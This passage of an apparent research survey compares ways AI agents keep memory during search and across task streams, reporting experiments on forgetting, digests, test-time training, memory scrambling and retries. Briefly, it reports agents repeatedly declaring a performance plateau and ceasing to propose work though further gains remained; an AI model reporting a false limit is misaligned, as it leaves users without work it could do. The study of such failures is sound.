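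| Starting point | Gain if agents continue | Gain if agents forget | Cost if they continue | Cost if they forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% | $6.66 | $3.44 |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% | $27.51 | $13.97 |
| Four agents that share programs | 1.4% | 9.2% | $24.67 | $15.32 |

Forgetting brought larger gains and cost about half as much, because the model no longer had to reread a long session. Each figure is an average of three runs from a single starting point, and results varied widely. For the agents that shared programs, the gains after forgetting had a standard deviation of 6.9 points. A new session begins with the full instructions, while a continued one gets only a short reminder, which could explain some of the effect.

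The agents' behaviour suggests why long sessions stop working. In the first ten proposals after the split, agents that had forgotten their history typically changed 40 lines of code, while those that kept it changed 6. The fresh agents also used about three times as many reasoning tokens.

In another task, the agents had to reduce the number of clock cycles a program needs on a simulated processor. Single agents with one continuous session ended 532 of 763 turns without proposing anything, and these turns used two-thirds of the money. In nearly all of these turns, the agent declared that it had reached a plateau. One agent concluded at 1,710 cycles that it had reached the practical limit, but later got down to 1,644. Teams that forgot their history reached 1,077 cycles.

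In code-repair experiments by Ye and colleagues, showing agents the transcript of a failed attempt made them less likely to give up. That transcript covered one short failure, whereas these sessions contained dozens of attempts and repeated statements by the agent that nothing more was possible.

On all four tasks, a team of agents whose history was cleared three times beat four separate agents on the same budget, by 10% on average. The team members could also read each other's programs, so this comparison can't separate the effect of forgetting from the effect of sharing. Every arm kept some memory, since even the agents whose history was cleared started from the best program.

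### Short digests of many attempts

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to fit an agent's history into a prompt of 32,000 tokens, as a compromise between discarding the history and keeping all of it. The agent made 100 attempts at each of ten machine learning competitions and 50 attempts at each of 50 programs for graphics processors. The study tested three models on both sets of tasks.

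The baseline put as many recent attempts as possible into the prompt and dropped older ones. It also kept a library of written lessons, and the agent selected some of them for each attempt. Each other version changed one part of this design.

| Change to the baseline | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| A short digest of every attempt, which the agent can open in full | +8.6% |
| One running summary of older attempts | +0.3% |
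| Delete lessons the agent has not selected for five attempts | +4.1% |
| Turn useful lessons into permanent rules | +3.0% |
| Merge similar lessons | +2.2% |

Separate digests scored highest with all three models on both sets of tasks. Prompts with digests contained records of 42 earlier attempts on average, compared with 6 in the baseline, and used a third fewer tokens for context. The running summary was just as short but lost the details of individual attempts. After the first tenth of a run, 12.0% of attempts set a new best score with digests, compared with 10.2% with the baseline and 9.7% with the summary.

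The library of lessons contributed less. The baseline scored only 2.1% higher than an agent with no library. By the end of a run with gpt-oss-120b on the competitions, the library held 312 lessons, compared with 31 in the version that deleted unused lessons.

These results help in choosing between kinds of memory, but Tam and colleagues did not compare memory with independent attempts. All versions had the same number of attempts, but the digests required extra model calls. The table's averages combine test scores with program speeds, so they show only roughly how large the differences between versions are.

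### Storing the gains in the model's weights

A model can also be trained on its own proposals during the search. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called TTT-Discover. The model gpt-oss-120b writes 512 solutions, the software scores them and adjusts a small set of weights added to the model, and the updated model writes the next 512. A run of 50 rounds produces 25,600 solutions and costs about $500.

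Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, which is the wrong aim when only the best solution counts. TTT-Discover instead maximizes log E[exp(βR)], where R is the score, E is the average over solutions, and a larger β gives more weight to high scores. Suppose one model always scores 1, while another scores 3 in a tenth of its attempts and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average (1 against 0.3), but with β = 2 training would favour the second, because the formula gives it about 3.7 against 2 for the first.

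Yuksekgonul and colleagues compare TTT-Discover on every problem with the best of 25,600 independent samples from the same model. This baseline controls for the number of proposals, but even a large lead over it would not isolate the effect of updating the weights, because TTT-Discover also starts new attempts from good earlier solutions. Hill Sampling shows that reusing solutions in this way can help without any training.

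On the Erdős problem, where lower is better, TTT-Discover reached 0.380876, compared with AlphaEvolve's 0.380923. Hill Sampling reached 0.380882 with the much smaller gpt-oss-20b. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but Hill Sampling achieved most of the improvement on AlphaEvolve without changing its model's weights.

Beck and colleagues tested weight updates more directly, using a different training method, evolution strategies. The software makes 64 copies of the model, adds a little random noise to the weights of each, and scores the programs they write. It then moves the model's weights towards those of the copies that scored well. On circle packing, this raised the average score but not the best one. The search found better programs when the software kept adding noise but didn't update the model based on the scores. Repeated sampling from the unaltered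 model did better still, and Hill Sampling did best.

*Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) compares weight updates with written memory inside the same search systems. The written memory contains practical lessons and ideas for algorithms, while the model's weights stay fixed. Written memory led to better scores than weight updates in every setting tested, with two search systems, three models and five mathematical problems. With Qwen3-8B in the TTT-Discover system, it also needed about 83% to 85% less computation, including the calls that wrote and read the memory. These results favour written memory over weight updates, but they don't show how much either improves on independent sampling.

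### Which kind of state helps

| State added to the search | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best program | Edits of the original program | Helped on two of three problems (Beck and colleagues) |
| Randomly chosen earlier programs | Independent programs | Better on four problems, worse on two, equal on three (Gideoni and colleagues) |
| Access to all old programs | Notebook, latest attempt and best program | Higher average at about the same cost (Yuan and colleagues) |
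| Record of earlier trials | Best program and its score | More than twice the improvement in one pair of runs (Ning and colleagues) |
| Digest of every attempt | Recent attempts in full | Better in all six settings (Tam and colleagues) |
| Whole session and all files | Best program and its score | Smaller gains at about twice the cost (Tan and colleagues) |
| Changed weights | Fixed weights | Worse than repeated sampling with evolution strategies on circle packing (Beck and colleagues) |

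The evidence for an advantage over memoryless search is clearest for remembering the best program so far, because that is the only thing Hill Sampling adds to such a search. The evidence for keeping a record of earlier attempts is also fairly good, but it depends on how the agent reads that record. LabBook did worse when the prompt included every old program than when the agent could choose which ones to open.

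This may also explain why removing the history hurt the agents in Parameter Golf but helped those in the study of forgetting. In Parameter Golf, each session began with a fresh context and a short selection from the record, so the agents could learn from past trials without rereading long conversations. The agents in the study of forgetting carried all their earlier reasoning with them. They also forgot only at intervals, so they could build up a new history after each restart. No experiment has yet tested whether they would do even better if they kept a short list of failed ideas and discarded the rest.

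## Experiments that carry memory to new tasks

To test whether memory helps on new tasks, experimenters use a task stream, in which the agent works through different tasks in order and adds to its memory along the way. They usually compare this with a stateless control, in which the same agent attempts each of the same tasks once and carries nothing from one to the next.

This control accounts for differences in difficulty but not for the compute the memory uses. A matched comparison would divide that compute across the tasks in the stream and give the stateless agent the same amount for extra steps or attempts.

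### Streams with a hidden structure

Memory can't help if the tasks in a stream have nothing useful in common, so Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) built six streams in *Continual Learning Bench* where earlier tasks reveal something that later ones need.

| Stream | Length | What the agent can learn | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels are in use, including silent ones | Overlap between the reported and true channels |
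| Database questions | 40 questions | How an unfamiliar database is organised | Correct answers with few queries |
| Software repairs | 19 faults | Where things are in two projects and how to test them | Correct repairs in few steps |
| Sales forecasts | 12 years | How demand grows for each kind of furniture | Accuracy |
| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three opponents | Profit |
| Patient survival | 20 sets of patient data | What determines survival in an invented disease | Accuracy |

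In the database stream, for example, the agent answers questions about products sold on Amazon. The column names are obscure abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can run up to 15 queries before it answers. A wrong answer scores 0, and a correct one scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, so a correct answer after three queries scores 0.8. Halfway through the stream, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

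Asawa and colleagues call the difference between the score with memory and the stateless score the gain. To average it over streams with different scales, they divide it by the most that the agent could have gained:

normalized gain = (score with memory − stateless score) / (maximum score − stateless score)

If an agent scores 0.2 without memory and 0.4 with it, and the maximum is 1, its normalized gain is 25%.

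### Plain history against purpose-built memory

The simplest memory in the experiment kept the whole conversation from all earlier tasks in the agent's prompt until the prompt was full. Asawa and colleagues compared this with a notepad that the model edits, with ACE's playbook, and with Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant ones. They also tested the commercial harnesses Claude Code and Codex, which keep one long conversation and shorten it automatically.

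| Model and memory | Normalized gain (95% interval) | Cost of all six streams |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain history | 25.4% (± 3.6) | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 23.9% (± 5.7) | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, notepad | 18.2% (± 3.4) | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 | 20.2% (± 5.9) | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4, plain history | 20.1% (± 9.1) | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex (one run) | 14.6% | $27.20 |
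| GPT-5.4, ACE | 8.6% (± 2.5) | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4, notepad | 7.8% (± 3.0) | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history outperforms purpose-built memory. This holds for the notepad and ACE, but Mem0 matched plain history on gain at the same cost. The tables don't list the cost of the stateless runs separately, so they don't show how many extra attempts the money spent on memory would have bought.

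The tie with Mem0 depends on which stateless run serves as the control. When Asawa and colleagues measured both systems against the same stateless run, plain history scored 20.1% and Mem0 15.1%, with intervals that overlap widely. The choice of run could matter because each system with memory ran five times, but its stateless version ran only once, and the intervals leave out chance variation in that single run. In poker, subtracting the gains from the scores shows that four systems based on GPT-5.4 won 0.68, 0.75, 1.11 and 1.18 big blinds (a standard bet) per hand in their stateless runs, although none of them carried anything from one hand to the next. Differences in their prompts may explain part of this spread.

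Memory could also hurt performance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 2.64 big blinds per hand without memory and only 0.96 with the notepad. In the sales stream, an agent had years of results to draw on but reacted mainly to the latest one. It decided its last forecasts had been too high, so it predicted that sales of one bed would stay flat at about 228 a year. After the next result, it decided that this forecast had been too low and predicted growth from 321 to 580 over five years.

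Much of the learning also helped only within a single stage of a stream. Most of the streams are split into stages by changes such as a new poker opponent or the changed database. On the first task of a new stage, ACE and GPT-5.4 with plain history both showed virtually no gain over the stateless agent. Their gains came from later tasks in the same stage.

### A shared control and more selective memory

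In *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, Huang and Ma (2026) used the same six streams but compared all memories with one shared control per model and stream, which they describe as the average of five stateless runs. They also tested RIKA, their own memory system, which is more selective about what the agent can read.

After every few tasks, RIKA uses model calls to extract short claims from the agent's records. If the environment has directly confirmed a claim, such as the name of a column, RIKA adds it to the agent's notes immediately. If a claim generalizes beyond what the agent has seen, RIKA adds it only once the supporting attempts outnumber the contradicting ones by three. RIKA can also remove a claim based on later evidence.

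| Model | Plain history | Mem0 | ACE | RIKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% | 14.0% | 6.7% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17.6% | 12.9% | 7.1% | 23.3% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 14.7% | 13.2% | 15.9% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.0% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 20.1% |

The table gives normalized gains. All four memories beat the stateless agent on average with every model, and RIKA did best. But with GPT-5.4, the six streams cost $25.89 with RIKA and $16.32 with plain history. The intervals around the gains are too narrow because they treat the stateless average as exact.

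The GPT-5.4 row is probably not an independent check on the earlier results. On five of the six streams, Huang and Ma's scores for the stateless agent, plain history, Mem0 and ACE are within about 0.001 per task of those from Asawa and colleagues. The scores for Gemini 3 Flash with plain history also match. New runs of a game as variable as poker would be very unlikely to match so closely, so both papers seem to use the same runs. Asawa and colleagues describe the stateless result as a single run. The new evidence comes from RIKA and from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3, two models that Asawa and colleagues did not test.

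Even a memory that helps on average can contain many bad entries. Huang and Ma split the memories of four systems into single claims, removed one claim at a time, and compared the agent's scores on later tasks with and without it. They called a claim harmful if the 95% interval for its effect lay entirely below zero. By this standard, 12% to 13% of Mem0's claims were harmful, as were 19% to 23% of ACE's and 26% to 33% of those from two systems that write skills. About 2.5% of claims with no effect would meet this standard by chance.

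The rates for software repairs need careful interpretation because the claims came from work on one project and the test used another. A note about where the first project's tests are stored is bound to mislead an agent working on the second. Still, the rates were similar in the other two streams that Huang and Ma tested, where the claims and the later tasks were more closely related.

### Assignments that build on each other

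*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses longer and more realistic work. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, which are separate assignments in the same job, and later levels draw on what the agent has learned about its tools, data and user. The agent must pass each level to reach the next. It keeps its memory and other saved state throughout, while the model's weights stay fixed.

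The experiment compared a setting where the agent could submit its work only once per level with one where it received detailed feedback after a failed submission and could revise and resubmit. Across 17 combinations of model and harness, feedback and resubmission raised the share of levels completed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the levels and all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks.

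The agent kept its memory in both settings, so the 5.3 points don't measure the benefit of memory. The second setting added feedback and an extra submission together. The ladder also magnifies the effect of any extra attempt. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each level would complete 28% of all levels on average. If it could retry each failed level once with the same chance of passing, it would complete 61% without learning anything.

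The benchmark could support a stateless control, since it can start an agent at any level and supply the files it needs. Comparing that agent with one that had worked through the earlier levels would show how much the experience helped beyond the files.

### Repeated runs and shuffled tasks

When an agent builds up memory over a stream of tasks, what it stores depends on which tasks come first and how they turn out. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for two well-known methods. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) saves step-by-step routines from successful attempts and shows the agent all of them. ReasoningBank saves more general advice from both successes and failures and retrieves what seems relevant. The agent used GPT-5-mini and worked through three sets of website tasks, with three full runs per method. The model that wrote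 the memories was told whether each attempt had succeeded.

| Method, standard task order | WebArena | VisualWebArena | SCUBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.8% | 54.9% | 29.7% |
| AWM | 54.1% | 54.5% | 28.0% |
| ReasoningBank | 56.3% | 55.6% | 31.1% |

Neither method clearly helped. ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of shopping, discussion and other sites, could easily be chance (p = 0.23). The original experiments with these methods found larger gains, but with weaker agents. In those experiments, ReasoningBank raised one agent's score from 46.7% to 53.9% on 684 of these tasks, whereas the agent in the new study solved 55.3% of them with no memory.

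Ye and colleagues then shuffled the WebArena tasks. In the standard order, the early tasks are mostly easy, and the agent's success rate falls over the run. In the two shuffled orders, ReasoningBank's 1.5-point gain over no memory became a 4.5-point loss, or about 37 tasks. In one of them, AWM scored 49.1% and ReasoningBank 49.8%. On VisualWebArena, which also requires the agent to understand images, shuffling hurt AWM but had less effect on ReasoningBank. Two shuffled orders are too few to show how much the result varies with order, but users are unlikely to bring their tasks in order of difficulty.

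Results also tended to vary more between runs with memory. On the WebArena tasks about the software platform GitLab, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. The standard deviation was higher with memory in 17 of 24 comparisons, though a standard deviation estimated from three runs is very uncertain.

The memories suggest how an early accident can affect later tasks. When a map site was slow to load, the agent estimated the distance between two places by applying a straight-line formula to their coordinates. This sometimes gave an accepted answer, so the formula entered the memory. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent later retrieved the advice and used the formula. In another case, the agent had to find a product for someone who grinds their teeth. It recommended seeing a dentist, failed the task,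 and saved a memory advising it to collect more details about a patient before giving medical guidance.

Ye and colleagues suspected that the model writing the memories had too little information about the tasks. They gave the model the grading criteria, the website's error messages and a warning against advice the agent couldn't follow, such as using a programming interface when it had only a browser. This raised ReasoningBank's score by 2.9 points in one shuffled order and 1.1 in the other, but it still scored lower than the agent without memory in both.

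### Spending the memory's budget on more steps

*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) used the shuffled streams to compare agents that have memory with a cheaper agent that has none. It tested what the plain agent could do with the tokens that memory uses. The memory systems were AWM, ReasoningBank and Agent Skill Induction (ASI), which saves routines as small programs. Agents with memory could take up to 10 steps per task. The plain agent could take up to 15, and simple software removed duplicated text from the web pages it read.

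The test used 655 WebArena tasks on four sites, with three runs for each method. The table shows the success rate and the average number of tokens per task, including those used to write or retrieve memories.

| Model | Plain agent, 15 steps | AWM | ASI | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.8%, 74,000 | 39.3%, 99,000 | 41.0%, 107,000 | 39.3%, 83,000 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32.7%, 90,000 | 27.0%, 89,000 | 29.0%, 100,000 | 24.6%, 81,000 |
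| Qwen 3.6-27B | 42.1%, 96,000 | 38.0%, 115,000 | 40.2%, 126,000 | 37.0%, 102,000 |

The plain agent had the highest average success rate with every model. With Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen, it also used the fewest tokens. On a smaller set of office tasks, WorkArena-L1, the plain agent tied with ReasoningBank at 55.6% and used about 9% fewer tokens.

Hajimiri and colleagues acknowledge that the budgets match only roughly. An agent decides as it goes how many steps to take, and the three memory methods use different numbers of tokens, so no single step limit could match them all. The plain agent, limited to 15 steps, usually used fewer tokens than the agents with memory, but on some tasks it used slightly more. With GPT-5.4 mini, it used more on average than both AWM and ReasoningBank.

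Further runs with Gemini 3 Flash largely remove this doubt. Without the software that shortens web pages, the plain agent with 15 steps solved an average of 45.4% of tasks across the four sites. It used about 83,000 tokens per task, almost the same number as ReasoningBank, which solved 39.3%. With only 10 steps, the plain agent still solved 41.4%. No agent with memory did better than that, so memory brought no average benefit with this model, even before counting the tokens it used.

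On the shopping site, AWM used about 6,000 tokens per task to write and manage its routines. The agent that read them used about 64,000 tokens, compared with 48,000 for a plain agent with the same limit of 10 steps. Using a cheaper model to write the routines would therefore save only a small part of the extra cost.

Giving an agent more steps is also different from giving it more attempts. On the shopping tasks, the plain agent with Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 47.8% of its attempts and solved 54.0% of the tasks at least once in three runs. With a reliable way to check the results, running each task three times could raise the success rate by about six points.

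These results apply to tasks that need little knowledge from earlier ones. Hajimiri and colleagues point out that WebArena and WorkArena-L1 tasks are largely self-contained, and that memory could do better when later tasks depend on information gathered over many earlier ones. They studied only memories that agents build as they work, not libraries prepared in advance for long-term use.

### A memory built from several attempts per task

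Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hippo*, found a much larger benefit on the same kind of web tasks. Their method learns by comparing several attempts at one task:

1. The agent makes several independent attempts at a task, all with the same memory in the prompt.
2. A model judges each attempt and writes a reflection if the attempt failed or succeeded for the wrong reasons.
3. Unless every attempt was sound, a model compares them and writes one lesson, with the conditions under which it applies.
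4. It checks the lesson against similar ones in the memory, then merges, replaces or deletes entries where they overlap or conflict.

All attempts at a task use the memory as it stood before that task, so the scores measure help from other tasks. Each score averages eight attempts per task. Agents could take up to 30 steps per attempt, except for a plain agent modelled on the one Hajimiri and colleagues tested, which could take up to 50.

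| Model, 764 WebArena tasks | No memory, 30 steps | No memory, 50 steps | ReasoningBank | Hippo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.2% | 65.1% | 64.4% | 72.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.8% | 36.4% | 34.6% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 39.0% | 41.9% | 39.8% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 35.8% | 38.4% | 37.3% | 43.6% |

Hippo beat the agent with the longer step limit by 4.5 to 7.8 points, so extra steps don't explain its gains. ReasoningBank was at most 1.5 points better than no memory, which agrees with what Ye and colleagues found in the standard order. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs, Hippo beat the agent without memory by 7.0 to 8.1 points with the same four models. These gains are large compared with the variation across three complete runs.

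Leaving lessons out of the memory may matter as much as including them. Song and colleagues also tested a version that kept adding lessons from successes and failures without merging or deleting any. Its performance improved at first, then declined and ended below that of the agent without memory.

Hippo compares less favourably with retries. On four WebArena sites, the agent without memory succeeded in 64.3% of its attempts but solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts. Hippo's 72.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol isn't directly comparable, because it is a success rate per attempt over five sites. The four sites probably exclude the map site, since the scores without memory on the other four also average 64.3%. Hippo averages 71.8% per attempt on those four.

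One attempt with Hippo's memory was thus about as likely to succeed as at least one of eight attempts without it. With eight attempts, however, someone has to recognise which one succeeded. If a reliable test can do that, a user who needs each task solved once gets almost the same result from plain retries. Hippo may still lead when both agents get eight attempts and a perfect verifier, because its chance of at least one success in eight can't be lower than its success rate per attempt and is probably higher.

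Hippo's 72.9% took more work than a single attempt, however. Its memory came from several attempts at every earlier task, plus the calls that judged those attempts, wrote reflections and revised the lessons. The agent without memory also made eight attempts per task for the evaluation, but its score is an average, so making more attempts doesn't raise it. The table therefore compares the quality of single attempts rather than what each agent achieves with the same budget. Song and colleagues themselves recommend that future studies use direct retries as a baseline, with comparable budgets, feedback and rules for success.

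For a user who would make only one attempt at each task, building the memory takes many extra attempts. If Hippo makes eight attempts at each of 100 tasks, that is 700 more than doing each task once, not counting its other model calls. If the user then stops updating the memory and uses it for 7,000 later tasks, the extra attempts average 0.1 per task, which is little for a gain of almost nine points. Over 100 later tasks, they average seven per task, and the plain agent could instead make eight attempts at each of them. This also assumes that a memory built from 100 tasks would help as much as the one in the experiment and that it would stay useful for 7,000 more.

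Song and colleagues attribute the gains to the lessons in the memory. Experiments can test this by replacing the lessons with meaningless text.

### Knowledge that a retry cannot find

On WebArena, most of what the agent needs is on the website, and a plain agent can find it with more steps or another attempt. In the radio monitoring stream of Continual Learning Bench, the current task does not contain the information the agent needs. The agent has to report every channel that belongs to a transmitter, but each scan shows only the transmitters active at that moment, so analysing the same scan again cannot reveal the silent ones.

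Without memory, the GPT, Claude and Gemini models tested by Asawa and colleagues each reached an average overlap of about 0.22, so the stronger models did no better than the weaker ones. With plain history, GPT-5.4 reached 0.51, because earlier scans had shown it channels that were now silent.

The memory also has to keep the right information. ACE, which turns experience into general lessons, stayed at 0.22 with GPT-5.4. Huang and Ma found a similar weakness in RIKA. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RIKA had the best average over all six streams but scored only 0.23 in radio monitoring, where plain history scored 0.52. A full record of past scans was more useful there than a selection of claims about them.

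Sales forecasting has the same structure. Each year, the agent receives one year of data from one of three stores and loses the older files unless it has saved them. A single year gives little information about long-term growth and none about the other two stores. GPT-5.4 scored 0.47 without memory and 0.77 with plain history.

In the database stream, by contrast, a stateless agent can discover how the database is organised, but it has to do so again for every question, and each query lowers its score. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.55 with memory and 0.21 without it. Retries would only repeat the exploration. A short description of the database written by a person might save the agent much of this work, but someone would have to update it when the database changed.

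## Experiments that remove or scramble the stored memory

If an agent's gain comes from what it remembered, deleting, shuffling or falsifying the memory should remove the gain. The agent with intact memory and the agent with altered memory make the same number of attempts and follow the same procedure, so extra attempts can't explain a difference between them. Scrambling the notes also controls for the presence of extra text, and it lets an experimenter damage one property of the memory at a time, such as the order of events or the score attached to each event.

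The comparison still needs an agent without notes, as these invented success rates show.

| No notes | True notes | Scrambled notes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 40% | The content of the notes produced the gain |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | Something else did, such as the presence of more text |
| 40% | 50% | 30% | The content helped, and the scrambled text also did harm |
| 40% | 40% | 30% | The notes were useless, but scrambled notes distracted the agent |
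| 40% | 40% | 40% | The agent ignored the notes or didn't need them |

Scrambling an agent's notes can lower its score by ten points whether or not the original notes helped, because scrambled notes can distract the agent. An experimenter who doesn't also test the agent without notes could mistake the effect of this distraction for evidence that memory is useful.

### Full records and written lessons

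Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, damaged two kinds of memory. Raw experience is full records of earlier successful attempts, and condensed experience is short lessons drawn from successes and failures. They call an agent faithful to its experience if changing that experience changes its behaviour. They measured changes in behaviour mainly through success rates.

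| Change | Full records | Written lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Keep the heading and delete the records | Keep the heading and delete the lessons |
| Shuffle | Put the steps in random order | Not used |
| Irrelevant | Substitute records of unrelated tasks | Substitute remarks such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
| Corrupt | Not used | Replace some words with error markers |
| Filler | Not used | Substitute rows of punctuation marks |

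They also ran agents with one kind of memory removed completely, including its heading.

The experiments covered four memory systems. ExpeL practises on a set of training tasks, then uses a fixed memory of records and lessons. The tested version of Dynamic Cheatsheet combines its running sheet with earlier questions and answers. ReasoningBank provides only lessons. G-Memory serves a team of agents and holds lessons, records that people selected in advance, and records of the team's own work. The study used 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and nine sets of tasks, although each system ran on only some of them.

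Damaging the full records usually mattered much more than damaging the lessons. The results for G-Memory with Qwen3-235B-A22B on the 134 ALFWorld tasks are typical.

| State of the memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Intact | 78.4% |
| Records of the team's own work emptied | 71.6% |
| Records selected by people replaced with unrelated ones | 47.8% |
| Lessons replaced with filler | 77.6% |

The team completed about 41 fewer tasks with the unrelated records and one fewer with the meaningless lessons. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the team's own records lowered success from 75.4% to 47.0%. Bad examples may have misled the agents and caused some of these losses. But removing the records completely also lowered scores on most tasks with ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet, so the real records did help. They may have helped partly by showing the agent what a valid action looks like, as any worked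 example would.

The full records might have made the lessons redundant, so Zhao and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank, which does not store full records. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered success on all four WebArena sites tested. Replacing them with irrelevant, corrupted or meaningless text made little difference and sometimes raised the score slightly. This suggests that some of the benefit came from having a block of text in the prompt. However, ReasoningBank brought little or no gain in other experiments on WebArena, so its lessons may have offered little benefit for scrambling to remove.

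The evidence that agents ignore lessons is weaker than the evidence that they use records. On 100 HotPotQA questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with ExpeL scored 53% with intact lessons and between 47% and 56% with damaged ones. If 15 questions changed outcome between two versions, chance alone could produce a difference of about eight points, so the test could miss a real benefit from the lessons. The corrupted lessons also remained partly readable. In the published example, error markers replaced a few words, but the advice to look up a person's exact name was still readable.

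### Three explanations for the weak effect of lessons

Zhao and colleagues first looked for faults in the lessons by examining WebArena tasks that an agent solved without lessons but failed with them. Some lessons distracted the agent from its goal, some described a page that no longer matched the current one, and some led it to skip a check. Depending on the site, distraction accounted for 62% to 79% of these failures with Qwen3-32B and 19% to 45% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

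In one task, a customer wanted to know the refund for a cancelled order, including shipping. The agent's memory included a lesson not to open an order if its total was already visible. The agent followed this lesson, reported a total from the order list and failed. Without the lesson, it opened the order and found the correct amount, $365.42.

This case shows an agent using a lesson, so it can't explain why agents would ignore lessons. It could explain why the average didn't change, if lessons help on some tasks and mislead the agent on others. The analysis doesn't show how often lessons helped, because it covered only tasks that the agent failed with lessons.

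The second explanation is that models give lessons little weight. The researchers divided the prompts of Qwen3 models using ExpeL into instructions, lessons, full records and the current attempt. They then estimated how much each part affected the output if the model's internal representation of its tokens changed slightly. Lessons consistently had little influence, full records had a moderate influence, and the current attempt dominated in the model's later layers. The pattern was similar in larger models. But they measured only the prompt before the agent's final action, and a lesson might already have shaped the plan by then.

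The third explanation is that some tasks don't require memory. On two sets of 100 questions that require combining several facts, Qwen3-32B with ExpeL scored 62% and 48%. When either kind of memory was damaged, it scored 63% to 65% on the first set and 43% to 47% on the second. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to knowledge the model acquired in training. The agent could also search Wikipedia, so it may have found the answers during the task.

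These explanations concern lessons carried to other tasks. In the code-repair experiments by Ye and colleagues, a lesson from a failed attempt at the same fault was estimated to help about as much as a transcript. A lesson may be easier to use when the agent faces the same problem again.

### Swapping the scores in a record

Scrambling a note damages several things at once. *REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces tests that instead change one relationship at a time in a list of past choices and their scores. Suppose strategy A scored 0.9 and strategy B scored 0.1. Swapping the scores tests whether the agent responds to results. Reordering the records, while keeping each strategy with its score, tests whether the agent responds to their order. Renaming the strategies throughout tests whether it prefers a particular name.

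In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra read 24 records and chose among four ways of selecting data to train a classifier. Swapping the scores in the records changed about 81% of its choices, after a correction for variation between repeated calls, while moving complete records, scores included, changed none.

Astra clearly used the scores, but an agent can use its memory without benefiting from it. In another experiment with the same kind of choice, swapping scores changed roughly 70% of decisions in preliminary runs, but in the main runs the average result was 0.673 with intact memory and 0.669 without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

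False records can hurt an agent far more than true records help it. In a longer task, Astra read the results of eight trials, ran three more and submitted a final design. It scored 0.618 with true records and 0.359 when the recorded scores were swapped. A simple program that picked its three trials at random and submitted the best design it had seen scored 0.610 with true records, so the large loss from false scores is weak evidence of how much Astra gained from true ones. Running three new trials didn't protect Astra from the false scores, perhaps because a bad design with a falsely high score still looked like the best choice.

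New feedback helped more when Astra had to choose a patch for a faulty program. Swapping the scores changed its first choice in 60% of runs but its final choice in only 17%, and the average score on hidden tests fell from 1.000 to 0.875. All four versions of this experiment included a history, so they can't show whether Astra would have found the correct patches without one.

### The comparison with extra sampling

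A separate part of the study comes closer to comparing memory with retries. It uses simple decision programs, not language models, in simulated research tasks. The main program, Outcome-Calibrated Recursive Research (OCRR), chooses among four sampling strategies and learns from the results. Xu and colleagues designed six alternatives to it and 48 independent series of tasks.

| Alternative to OCRR | What the comparison tests |
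|---|---|
| No Update, which always makes the same choice | Does learning from results beat a fixed rule? |
| Shuffled Outcome | Does it matter which result belongs to which choice? |
| Generic Memory | Would a general-purpose memory do as well? |
| Generic Skill | Would a general-purpose skill do as well? |
| Static Predictor, which receives average results for all four choices | How does learning compare with information supplied in advance? |
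| Extra Sampling | Could more sampling replace learning? |

The only confirmatory comparison, the one designated to test the main hypothesis, was between OCRR and No Update. Extra Sampling was a secondary check on efficiency. If OCRR beat No Update, that would show that learning beats a fixed rule, but not that it beats extra attempts.

No Update also differs from OCRR in more than memory, because OCRR with an empty memory would choose a different strategy from the one No Update always uses. Xu and colleagues therefore defined another control that keeps OCRR's decision rule but discards every result, which isolates the effect of the stored results more cleanly.

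### A robot that could try another cup

*Beyond Success Rate* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that clearing a robot's memory had no visible effect on its success rate. The study tested simulated robots whose models turn camera images and instructions into movements. In a shell game, the robot had to touch the correct cup. It played each game twice, and its memory could carry records from the first attempt into the second. Over 200 pairs of second attempts, the robot succeeded 86.5% of the time both with those records and after the researchers had cleared them.

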